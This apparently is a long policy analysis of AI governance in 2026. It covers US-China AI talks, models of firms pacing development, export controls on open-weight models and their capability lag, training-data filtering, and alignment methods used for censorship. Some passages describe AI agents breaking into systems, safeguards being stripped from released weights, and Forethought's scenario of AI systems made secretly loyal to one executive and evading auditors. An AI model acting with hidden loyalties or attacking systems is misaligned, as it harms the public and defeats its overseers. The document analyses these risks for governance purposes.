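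The second body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with nearly 170 states taking part. In their statements, they said very little about which forum should stop AI from becoming a risk to peace or security, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The recurring theme on which they might make commitments was access to the technology. A survey of written submissions before the meeting found similar priorities. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, IT-Online reported in *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026).

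That preference is understandable in countries that fear being left behind, and it might help. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised members access to peaceful nuclear technology if they accepted controls, and the Montreal Protocol gained a fund to help poorer countries comply. A treaty that offered AI systems and training in return for action against misuse would at least give governments something they have asked for.

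So far the Dialogue has produced a non-binding 18-page summary by its two chairs, released on 8 September. The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). If AI capability keeps doubling every four months, it will have grown nearly sixfold between the two sessions.

Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, launched a network of national AI institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. A year later, they dropped "safety" from its name. The institutes run joint tests and compare methods, so their work could one day supply the technical part of a verification system. But the network has no inspectors, and China does not belong to it.

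The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, comes closest to binding governments. Countries outside Europe can join the treaty, which takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it exempts national security and lets each participating country decide how to deal with private companies that are not acting for the state. It relies on the participating countries' reports and meetings and imposes no penalties, so a government could comply fully and still do little about hackers.

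The most important talks involve only two countries. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. In the statements quoted by ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called AI "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name, while the Chinese government used the ordinary term. The difference in names may not matter much, but neither passage defines an incident, which matters more.

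On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

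The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only major operations. It appears to extend a 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. It limits what the two armies do and does not address crime.

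The incident channel could be more useful against misuse. An American official who learned that someone in China was attacking hospitals with AI agents would know whom to call, and the Chinese police might want to help. It would be much less useful against spying like the 2025 campaign, which Anthropic attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state.

### Proposals to slow down

If international institutions can't act faster, slowing AI development is an option. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), the letter urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing for slower progress so that safety research and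 institutions could catch up. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace within the industry, and then cooperating globally. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

Slower AI progress would leave rules less outdated by the time they took effect. If capability doubled every eight months instead of every four, a law that took two years would face systems 8 times as capable as those its drafters knew, instead of 64 times. But slowing down wouldn't remove any tool that criminals already have, and institutions could waste the extra time.

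Opponents mainly object that a company that slows down will lose to a rival that doesn't, and that government intervention could protect the leading companies' profits from newcomers. Support for intervention from those companies' leaders does not ease that last suspicion.

At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump is nevertheless continuing his dialogue with China. Bessent supported Trump's opposition to global rules by arguing that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against cyberattacks that use dangerous Chinese models. A lead does help defenders who can use the better models, but it did not protect Deere,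 and the October hacker appears to have used Claude Code, an American product.

### When rivals slow down together

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two companies would slow down out of self-interest, without a government making them. In their model, each company chooses a speed between zero and one at every moment. A safety threshold, which can stand for alignment research or for the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. Racing means moving at speed one, and pacing means moving at *g*. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits can strike at any time.

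A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. The result depends on the size of the disaster risk, which the authors summarise as an "effective hazard", in comparison with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies race, and they cannot settle into permanent pacing.
- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are stable, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.
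- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and a policy of always racing isn't.

An example with invented figures shows where the cutoffs come from. Suppose a company's own racing adds 40% a year to its profits, a rival's racing takes off 20%, and pacing means developing at half speed so that safety work can keep up. Profits grow 20% a year if both companies race and 10% if both pace. Pacing together lowers each company's growth by 10 points, which is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above about 10% a year. A leader who paces while the rival races loses 20 points, so pacing alone is worthwhile only above about 20%. If the chance of disaster is between 10% and 20%, both companies would be better off pacing, but neither wants to start alone.

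The companies tolerate these alarming levels of risk because, as in the dangerous valley, they ignore everyone else's losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies cared about the wider damage. Pacing also has to begin early enough. If the leading system is already far above the threshold, the leader would lose so much by waiting for safety to catch up that it keeps racing, even when the companies would have paced from a better starting point.

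The analysis then allows companies to hide their progress. Each new model stays internal for a fixed period, and the rival sees it only when the company deploys it. A company that cheats can race in secret during that period and build a lead of (1 − *g*) times the period's length before the rival reacts. When the risk is too low for pacing, observation makes no difference. When the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any delay. In between, provided the risk never climbs above the upper cutoff, pacing lasts only if the delay is shorter than some limit.

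Their formula gives that limit for the invented example, if the companies also discount future profits at 25% a year and the risk is constant above the threshold:

| Yearly risk of disaster | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 11% | 8 months |
| 12% | 17 months |
| 15% | 4 years |

Near the lower cutoff, even a delay of a few weeks can be too long. This strongly supports Amodei's first proposal, because an evaluator inside a company can report progress before a model is released, and companies could gain by committing to such openness. The equivalent between states would be inspection. The paper suggests that its results might apply to the United States and China, but it models profit-seeking firms and doesn't prove that they do. The rise in CFC-11 emissions went unreported for about five years, and a delay that long would break a pacing agreement in all three rows.

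In the model, hidden systems pose no risk until a company releases them, but the agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was internal. Evaluators would therefore be useful for safety as well as for trust.

A larger gap is that the model's reason for pacing, that a disaster ruins both companies, doesn't apply to ordinary misuse. A hundred website break-ins cost the sites' owners money but leave AI companies' profits more or less intact, so self-interest gives the companies little reason to slow down. They might slow down for fear of a catastrophic attack that brought down the whole industry, but for ordinary crime the restraint has to come from outside, for example from a law that makes them pay for the damage.

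In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model how an outside regulator should influence a single company. The company may know more than the regulator, and may gain more or suffer less from the technology than society does. Everyone learns about the dangers partly by waiting and partly by expanding the technology, an expansion that can't be reversed. The paper compares an adaptive speed limit with other ways of influencing the company, including taxes and fixed ceilings. The speed limit caps how far the technology may expand in each period and changes as new information arrives.

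In one formal model of technology regulation, a suitable speed limit provably gives society the best guarantee in the worst case, whatever the company knows and whichever of the allowed preferences it has. The regulator sets the limit at the pace it would choose itself, given only its own information. A company that goes slower than the limit is usually holding back because it has learned something or expects to, and its caution never leaves society worse off. If the technology has a finite number of levels, this is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace, so a company gains nothing by stalling in the hope of a better deal. The model also extends to cases where a slower pace gives people time to write laws or develop defences.

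The regulator in this model can see how far the technology has advanced and stop it absolutely at the cap. No international body can do either for AI, and under Trump the United States will not help create one that can. National governments could still set limits for their own companies, but the proof doesn't cover that case, because two countries with different limits would bring back the race between rivals.

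## Why openly released model weights limit what governments can control

Governments enforce speed limits, licences and recall orders through a company that still controls its model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run and alter a copy, and the developer cannot switch those copies off.

### Controls that end with publication

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how much a government can do before a model's weights are released. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. The order took effect, though it was blunt and cut off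 innocent customers.

Two months later the Chinese developer Z.ai judged its new model, GLM-5.3, so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks and gave access only to selected security partners. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public it couldn't control how people modified or used them.

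The table lists the main controls and what happens to each.

| Control | On the developer's servers | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Checking customers | The developer can limit risky functions to people it has approved | Anyone can download the model |
| Monitoring | The developer can look for signs of an attack in users' requests | Nobody else sees what a private copy is doing |
| Refusal | Training and separate filters block harmful requests | The filters no longer apply, and users can often undo the training |
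| Closing accounts | The developer can cut off an offender | There is no account to close |
| Repairs | One update strengthens a weak safeguard for everyone | Old copies stay as they were |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Copies go on working |

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) considers the loss permanent.

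The removal of refusals matters most to the dispute about alignment, because training a model to refuse reduces misuse only while the developer controls the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to obey their instructions, and better techniques for making models obedient will help that person as well as the developer.

Hosting companies can still apply some of the controls. Large open models need far more computing power than most people own, so many users rent access from a company that runs the model for them. Amazon, Microsoft and specialists such as Together AI offer this service, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. A host can check its customers and close their accounts, much as a developer can. But a criminal can choose a careless or foreign host, or buy the hardware to run the model.

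### How far open models trail closed ones

Governments have some warning before open models gain an ability, because the best closed models usually gain it first. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures this lag with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average. The lag grows to six months if the open model must score higher than the closed one.

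Epoch AI thinks these figures may understate the lag. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Leading companies also don't release some of their best models, so the index can't include them.

For assessing misuse, hacking ability is a more useful measure than general ability. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and tested them on simulated company networks. It compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with older closed models. Its American counterpart, CAISI (since renamed CAISSI), also tested GLM-5.2. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different public index of general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the newest estimate for hacking, from October.

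| Source | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| yaroslavvb | General | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

These measurements don't clearly show whether open models' lag is shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released in most of 2025, so the later estimate of four to seven months suggested that open models were catching up. GLM-5.3 then came out at the top of the newer range, though on a different test. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat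 those jumps, and doesn't apply to other abilities, such as biology.

A lag measured in months can also hide an ability that open models lack altogether. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The best closed models achieved the most serious result, running any code they chose on the target, for an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3 achieved it for none. On a simulated company network without defenders, though, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of an attack in one of ten attempts, and a similarly low success rate was enough for the October hacker.

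### A capability that arrives before the rule

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability and an open model matches it four months later. Legislators start work as soon as the ability first appears and have a law in force after 12 months, which is quicker than most AI legislation. For the last eight of those months, anyone can download a model with the ability and no rule covers it.

If the lag were seven months instead of four, the gap would shrink to five months. If the law took two years, as the FRONTIER Act might, the gap would be 20 months with a four-month lag and 17 with a seven-month lag. The time a legislature takes therefore matters much more than the exact lag. A regulator could close the gap by treating the closed model as a warning, if it could act within four months, as China's internet regulator did with its 2023 rules on generative AI, or already had the power to stop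 a release.

A law passed after a model's weights are released can't recall the copies people already have. It can require hosts to check their customers, order websites to stop distributing the model, and punish people who commit crimes with a copy, if the police find them. Controls on hosts also become less effective over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best AI within a year or less, so if a law takes 12 months to come into effect, a criminal might by then be able to run an equivalent model at home.

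The law could still take effect in time to address the next danger. By the second January, open models would be about as capable as closed models were the previous September. A rule against publishing anything stronger would keep the abilities that closed models gained after September out of open models, if it covered every developer able to build a model with those abilities.

### European, American and Chinese rules

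Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must keep for regulators and business customers. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most powerful ones. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has systemic risk.

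Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU AI Act's threshold. The European Commission can still put a model in the stricter category, and the EU Act applies to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe. But an order to recall an open model wouldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded. The FRONTIER Act's threshold, 10²⁶ operations, is about ten times what DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. V4-Pro is one of the two models whose hacking ability AISI put only months behind the leaders, so a threshold based on training compute can miss the models most useful to criminals.

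American policy currently favours open models. In August 2026 the White House gave companies a framework for testing advanced models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models are exempt. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and submission is voluntary. People familiar with the plan told reporters that open models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply.

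An article in Tech Policy Press argues that developers should have to reduce a model's risks to an acceptable level whether or not they publish its weights. This seems right, since publication is a business choice and makes mistakes harder to correct. The main difficulty, raised by an article in Just Security, is that if Washington shut down American open models, the universities, start-ups and governments that rely on them would probably turn to Chinese ones, and China's progress might not slow at all.

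A licensing law could also fail in court. American judges have sometimes treated computer code as speech, and they are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publishing. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme.

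Most of the leading open models come from China, so the Chinese government has more power over their release than the EU or the US does. Its signals have been mixed. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, and some observers took this to mean that China had decided to keep releasing open models. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi also asked for "security and controllability" in the same speech, and that Chinese officials routinely insist on both goals even when they conflict.

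In October, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some model weights. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times) reports that a Commerce Ministry spokesperson cited the risk of criminals or other hostile groups attacking critical infrastructure. The draft would cover models that have at least two trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also lists a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Public consultation ran until 15 November. The controls would exclude technology already in the public domain, and open-source exports could get automatic licences, so the effect depends on how officials use their discretion.

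Chinese companies have begun to change what they publish. In November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent had cut hacking functions from its Hy4 model before release, Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba had launched its newest flagship without publishing the weights. They quote an analyst who thinks Beijing increasingly sees hacking ability as a strategic asset, so safety may not be the only motive. Still, a draft rule seems to have influenced releases within weeks, which no proposal in Congress has done.

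None of this affects the models already in circulation. The security firm CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Other developers have also built on Chinese weights. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* cites Rakuten AI 3.0, which was Japan's largest model when it launched in March 2026 and is built on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's Sea-Lion, which is built on Alibaba's Qwen.

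### What open models add to existing tools

Defenders of openness argue that a release is dangerous only to the extent that it adds to the tools criminals already have. OpenAI applied this test before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and found that an existing open model scored at or near the same level. They concluded that the release would increase biological risk slightly at most.

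Closed models have also caused a lot of trouble. The spies Anthropic caught in 2025 used Claude, and OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face a few weeks before the company's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models in August 2026. Brockman, whose company competes with open models, said that those with hacking skills near the state of the art would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites the Kimi K3 results to suggest that the threat may be smaller than the alarm implies.

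However, the Kimi K3 comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because the testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal has to choose between an open model that will help and a stronger closed model that may refuse, and whose provider may report the request or close the account.

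AISI estimated that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

The test also depends on what the new model is compared with. If a release passes whenever it is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, twelve releases that each add 10% to the danger would all pass, and together they would more than triple it. A fixed baseline, such as what criminals could do in 2024 without AI agents, would avoid this, though it would also count harm that blocking the new release can't undo.

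### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer may be able to make a published model less dangerous by filtering its training data, which means removing text on a dangerous subject before training. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, including Casper, tried this with biology on models of about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The filtered models were worse at answering questions about dangerous biology but did as well as unfiltered models on other subjects. They also withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as models with earlier kinds of protection. Their main weakness was that they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

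Related work on tamper resistance tries to make a finished model hard to retrain for harmful purposes. The results have been less encouraging, because some methods that looked durable in their inventors' tests failed when other researchers varied the attack. AISI believes that no current approach guarantees safety but that several could meaningfully reduce risk, especially together.

Hacking will probably be harder to filter out of training data than biology, since hackers and programmers need much of the same knowledge. In its model description, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes all the model's gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a huge body of text, and reports that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai calls the ability emergent, but Axios reported that the company had deliberately trained the model on hacking exercises. Filtering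 the original text would probably not have prevented an ability that grew so much during post-training.

Filtering suits weak regulators because it happens before release, while the developer still controls the model and an inspector can ask for proof. It is also technical work that many alignment researchers could do. But a rule requiring filtering would have to cover every developer near the frontier, or criminals would use the models made without it.

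### Defence, preparation and the spread of power

Open weights help defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents because safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests. By Z.ai's own count, its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. The company also offers to scan open-source projects. AISI adds that organisations can run open models without sending data to anyone, that no provider can take the models away, and that some safety research needs access to weights.

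Attackers can benefit from defenders' own repairs. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Finding more flaws makes people safer only if repairs reach users quickly, and AI is shortening the time available.

AISI describes the open-weight lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models look for weaknesses before everyone else gets similar abilities. If its range of four to seven months applied to the jump closed models made in April 2026, open models would catch up between August and November. Epoch AI's figure for GLM-5.3 suggests that the model, released in August, matched the closed models of January or February, so defenders still had an advantage in August. Large companies can do a lot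 with a few extra months, but a small firm with no security staff may not know that the period has begun.

Supporters of openness also want to prevent a few companies or officials from controlling a technology everyone depends on. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models can be critical to preventing top-down control, including government interference with access to information. Regulators are troubled that released models cannot be recalled, but this also protects against recalls made for bad reasons. Kosoy's question about how much power money buys still applies, because firms and states with large data centres can run more and better copies than ordinary people.

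The Manhattan Institute proposes giving leading American companies the antitrust protection they want for cooperating on security if they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. The models would first have to pass independent risk evaluations. The institute thinks there is a narrow range of models strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. Finding that range would take evaluators with the staff and authority to refuse a release, and CAISI has little money and no such authority.

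## When the government or the developer is the one misusing AI

An evaluator with the authority to block a release could block one for bad reasons, such as the model giving answers that embarrass the president. Critics and defenders of narrow alignment research mostly picture governments as well-meaning but slow. But governments and AI developers also operate AI systems, and public institutions may be unable to stop an operator that wants to do harm, because the operator may run those institutions or have better AI than they do.

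### Seizing power with obedient systems

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how a small group or even one person could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. The AI systems they have in mind are far more capable than those of April 2025, when they were writing, and would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning political strategy and hacking.

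Today even dictators depend on other people. A general planning a coup has to persuade soldiers to join, and a president who wants to prosecute opponents needs officials to do the work. Some will refuse, and others will talk to journalists. AI systems that obey one leader would remove the need for this cooperation. In one scenario, a country hurries to replace its soldiers with robots because of tension with a rival, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders but don't specify which takes priority, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. He wouldn't need to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep the rest from intervening.

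The loyalty could also be secret. Suppose a chief executive has replaced most of the company's researchers with obedient AI systems and tells those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, until some of them were running weapons that the army had tested and bought. In 2025 this would have been very hard to hide, because it took a lot of technical work and researchers could train only crude deception into a model. Forethought acknowledges that detection will improve too. But outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are checking, or too little access to its training data.

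The last danger is that a few people have abilities that nobody else can match. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes an executive and a handful of trusted researchers who get unrestricted use of their company's next model and gradually use it to gather power. Restricting access makes sense against criminals, as when OpenAI limited the full hacking functions of GPT-6 Astra to a small group, but it also leaves fewer people who could resist a plot. Forethought recommends sharing dangerous abilities with several trusted groups, such as auditors and legislators from all the major parties, which would avoid both a monopoly and general release.

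In all these scenarios the AI does what its operator wants. The authors think the danger would exist even if alignment failed, because plotters might rely on systems that only seemed loyal and later lose power to them. Obvious misalignment would be more likely to deter plotters, which supports the critics' fear that better alignment helps bad operators. But finding a secret loyalty is itself an alignment problem, and the authors want more research on it.

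These are scenarios, so they don't show how likely such a coup is. They depend on AI that can replace people in armies, ministries or laboratories, and a government could decide not to let AI replace them.

### Alignment methods as tools of censorship

Governments and companies already use alignment methods to control what people can find out. In *Position*, a machine-learning conference paper, Ball and Hackemann (2026) call these methods a "censor's toolkit". Because societies disagree about where free speech ends, they count a use as misuse only if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision.

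They go through the main stages at which a developer shapes a model:

| Stage | Ordinary use | A censor's use | How lasting the change is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the training data | Leaving out adult and unsafe websites | Leaving out events or opinions that the authorities dislike | Very, since the model never learns the material |
| Training the finished model to behave | Teaching it to refuse requests for bomb instructions | Teaching it to refuse political questions | Fairly, though skilled users can get around it |
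| Controls while the model is running | Hidden instructions and filters against harmful answers | Hidden instructions and filters that favour one side | Not very, but cheap and quick to change |

Most of their evidence comes from China. The country regulated generative AI faster than any other government, and its 2023 measures also require the output to reflect "socialist core values". The regulator reportedly makes developers prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of the prompts to be refused concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. DeepSeek's chatbot and Baidu's Ernie Bot won't discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Ball and Hackemann also cite Financial Times journalists who watched another Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

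The censorship can spread without anyone intending it. Western models give more censored answers to prompts in simplified Chinese because the Chinese government had already influenced the Chinese text they were trained on.

A company's owner can also misuse its AI. Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers from his chatbot Grok that he disagreed with, and Grok's tone soon changed, apparently because the company had edited its hidden instructions. One new instruction, to be more "politically incorrect", led Grok to praise Hitler. That was an alignment failure, but it began with Musk deliberately pushing Grok towards his own politics.

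All this is good evidence that censors use alignment methods, but much weaker evidence that alignment research has made censorship worse. Editing a chatbot's instructions takes no research, and China can block foreign models, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge. Research probably matters most where it makes refusals harder to get around. The tricks that let a criminal extract attack code from a chatbot can also let a student in Beijing get answers about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, and a developer who blocks those tricks blocks them for both. Removing dangerous biology from training data can also help censors, because an official who can demand proof that a model has no knowledge of pathogens could demand the same proof about the massacre.

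Ball and Hackemann nevertheless reject a halt to alignment research. They point to people whom badly aligned chatbots reportedly drove to suicide, to criminals who would find unprotected models more useful, and to the greater damage that misaligned systems could do as they act with less supervision. They want developers to disclose their alignment methods at least to independent auditors, and they want many competing models, so that users of a censored one can switch. Neither measure helps much if the censor is the government, and they admit that nobody in the debate has an answer to that yet. Their best suggestion, which could expose censorship but not stop it, is a set of public tests for censorship and political bias that outsiders can run without the developer's cooperation.

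### Whose goals count

A chatbot that refuses to discuss Tiananmen may be perfectly aligned with the company that runs it. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) calls this direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals regardless of the effects on other people. A socially aligned system pursues society's goals and takes account of everyone it affects. The paper classes Christiano's definition of alignment as direct alignment.

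In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network, and it makes politics more polarised. If Mark is dismayed, direct alignment has failed, because he didn't get what he wanted. If he doesn't mind, direct alignment has succeeded and social alignment has failed, even though the software and the damage are the same.

One might hand the job of social alignment to the government, but a society doesn't have a single set of goals for the government to pass on. Suppose three voters rank who should control the most powerful AI systems:

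| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Companies | A national agency | An international body |
| Ben | A national agency | An international body | Companies |
| Cem | An international body | Companies | A national agency |

Two of the three prefer companies to the agency, two prefer the agency to the international body, and two prefer the international body to companies. Whichever option wins, a majority prefers another. The French philosopher Condorcet noticed this problem in 1785. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, under some modest conditions, the only method of combining people's preferences that always avoids it is to let one person dictate.

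Korinek and Balwit therefore ask AI systems to respect only the choices on which a society broadly agrees, such as saving lives. Larger groups agree on less, although presumably almost everyone wants to avoid human extinction. Korinek and Balwit are also wary of well-meaning operators. An operator who sincerely tries to carry out society's wishes becomes a dictator once they misjudge those wishes, and without a democratic process nobody can correct the mistake. This problem applies equally to Critch's imaginary Alpha Corp and to a government that has stopped holding fair elections.

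They use surveillance to show how AI can remove a protection that nobody had needed to write into law. When watching people took a lot of labour, governments could watch only their most important suspects, so a law against mass surveillance would have been redundant. With AI, mass surveillance takes little labour, so the law becomes necessary.

Society can impose rules on the operators of AI systems or on the systems themselves. Rules for operators work only if the operators obey them and the systems obey the operators. Korinek and Balwit think rules imposed directly on systems, such as a requirement that lending software be unbiased, can make up for a dishonest operator. When the operator is the state, though, somebody outside the government has to enforce those rules, even if engineers can build systems that refuse unlawful orders.

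LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that a system is only ever aligned for somebody. He uses the economic theory of what goes wrong when one party delegates a task to another. Developers may state the objective badly, people may be unable to see what the system is doing, or those involved may want different things. A system with a clear objective and open workings can therefore still be misaligned for those whose interests its owners ignored. LaCroix would ask whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and what was given up to align it.

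LaCroix's main example is the software that sends police back to the neighbourhoods they already patrol most. A department that didn't mind this result would have no reason to buy better software. The residents, who bear most of the harm, have the least power to correct the system. LaCroix groups regulators with developers and customers as people who help shape the system, and contrasts them with the people who only live with its effects. This is a useful correction to the idea that regulators are neutral.

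LaCroix expects alignment to get harder as systems become more general and affect more kinds of people. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, was comparatively easy to align because its task is narrow and measurable and few people have conflicting interests in it. He doubts that a fair procedure for choosing objectives would be enough, since the objectives could still be badly stated, the system could be opaque, and powerful groups would still have more influence over the procedure.

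He concludes that alignment is fundamentally a problem of governance. That follows from his broad definition of alignment, but the narrow problem remains, because even a fair and open council would need software that carried out its decisions. His remedies, which include audits, public consultation and ways for affected people to contest decisions, also assume that institutions will listen to those people.

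### When demands for governance are unjust

Critch wanted researchers to anticipate public demands on AI companies and make those demands easier to satisfy. Daniel Filan objected in 2020 that Critch's post seemed to treat such demands as good by default. He worried that established companies could capture the rules, and that rules could come from people who know little about an activity and don't care whether its legitimate forms survive. He suggested that most Americans would see either abortion rules in conservative states or gun rules in liberal states as examples of the second problem.

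Filan also disliked Critch's praise for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Critch had said it established humanity's bargaining position over technology companies, at least in Europe. Filan replied that this confused the people of Europe with the European Union. He argued that company boards already answer to some people's interests and that the law added those of some others, so one has to ask whether the new arrangement is better.

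He made a partial exception for human extinction. Nearly everyone wants to survive, and outsiders may judge a company's dangers with less bias than its staff do, so he thought letting more people make demands would probably help. But he considered the structure of governance more important than the number of participants.

Critch answered that he valued the law mainly because it got governments to start deciding what companies may design their systems to infer about people. Later rules could stop systems from using personal data to manipulate people. He rejected Filan's analysis but agreed that researchers should help only with demands that are in fact legitimate. Neither offered a test for legitimacy in that exchange, so their agreement settles little. Critch's willingness to start with an imperfect law is reasonable only where voters and courts can improve it later.

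### Judging capacity and accountability separately

A state can have plenty of governance capacity but very little accountability, which depends on whether courts, legislators, voters and journalists can find out what officials are doing and stop them. Governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack staff. AI inspectors could make up for that shortage and catch a great many hackers, but Forethought warns that cheap AI labour would also let a leader enforce every minor law against opponents while leaving supporters alone.

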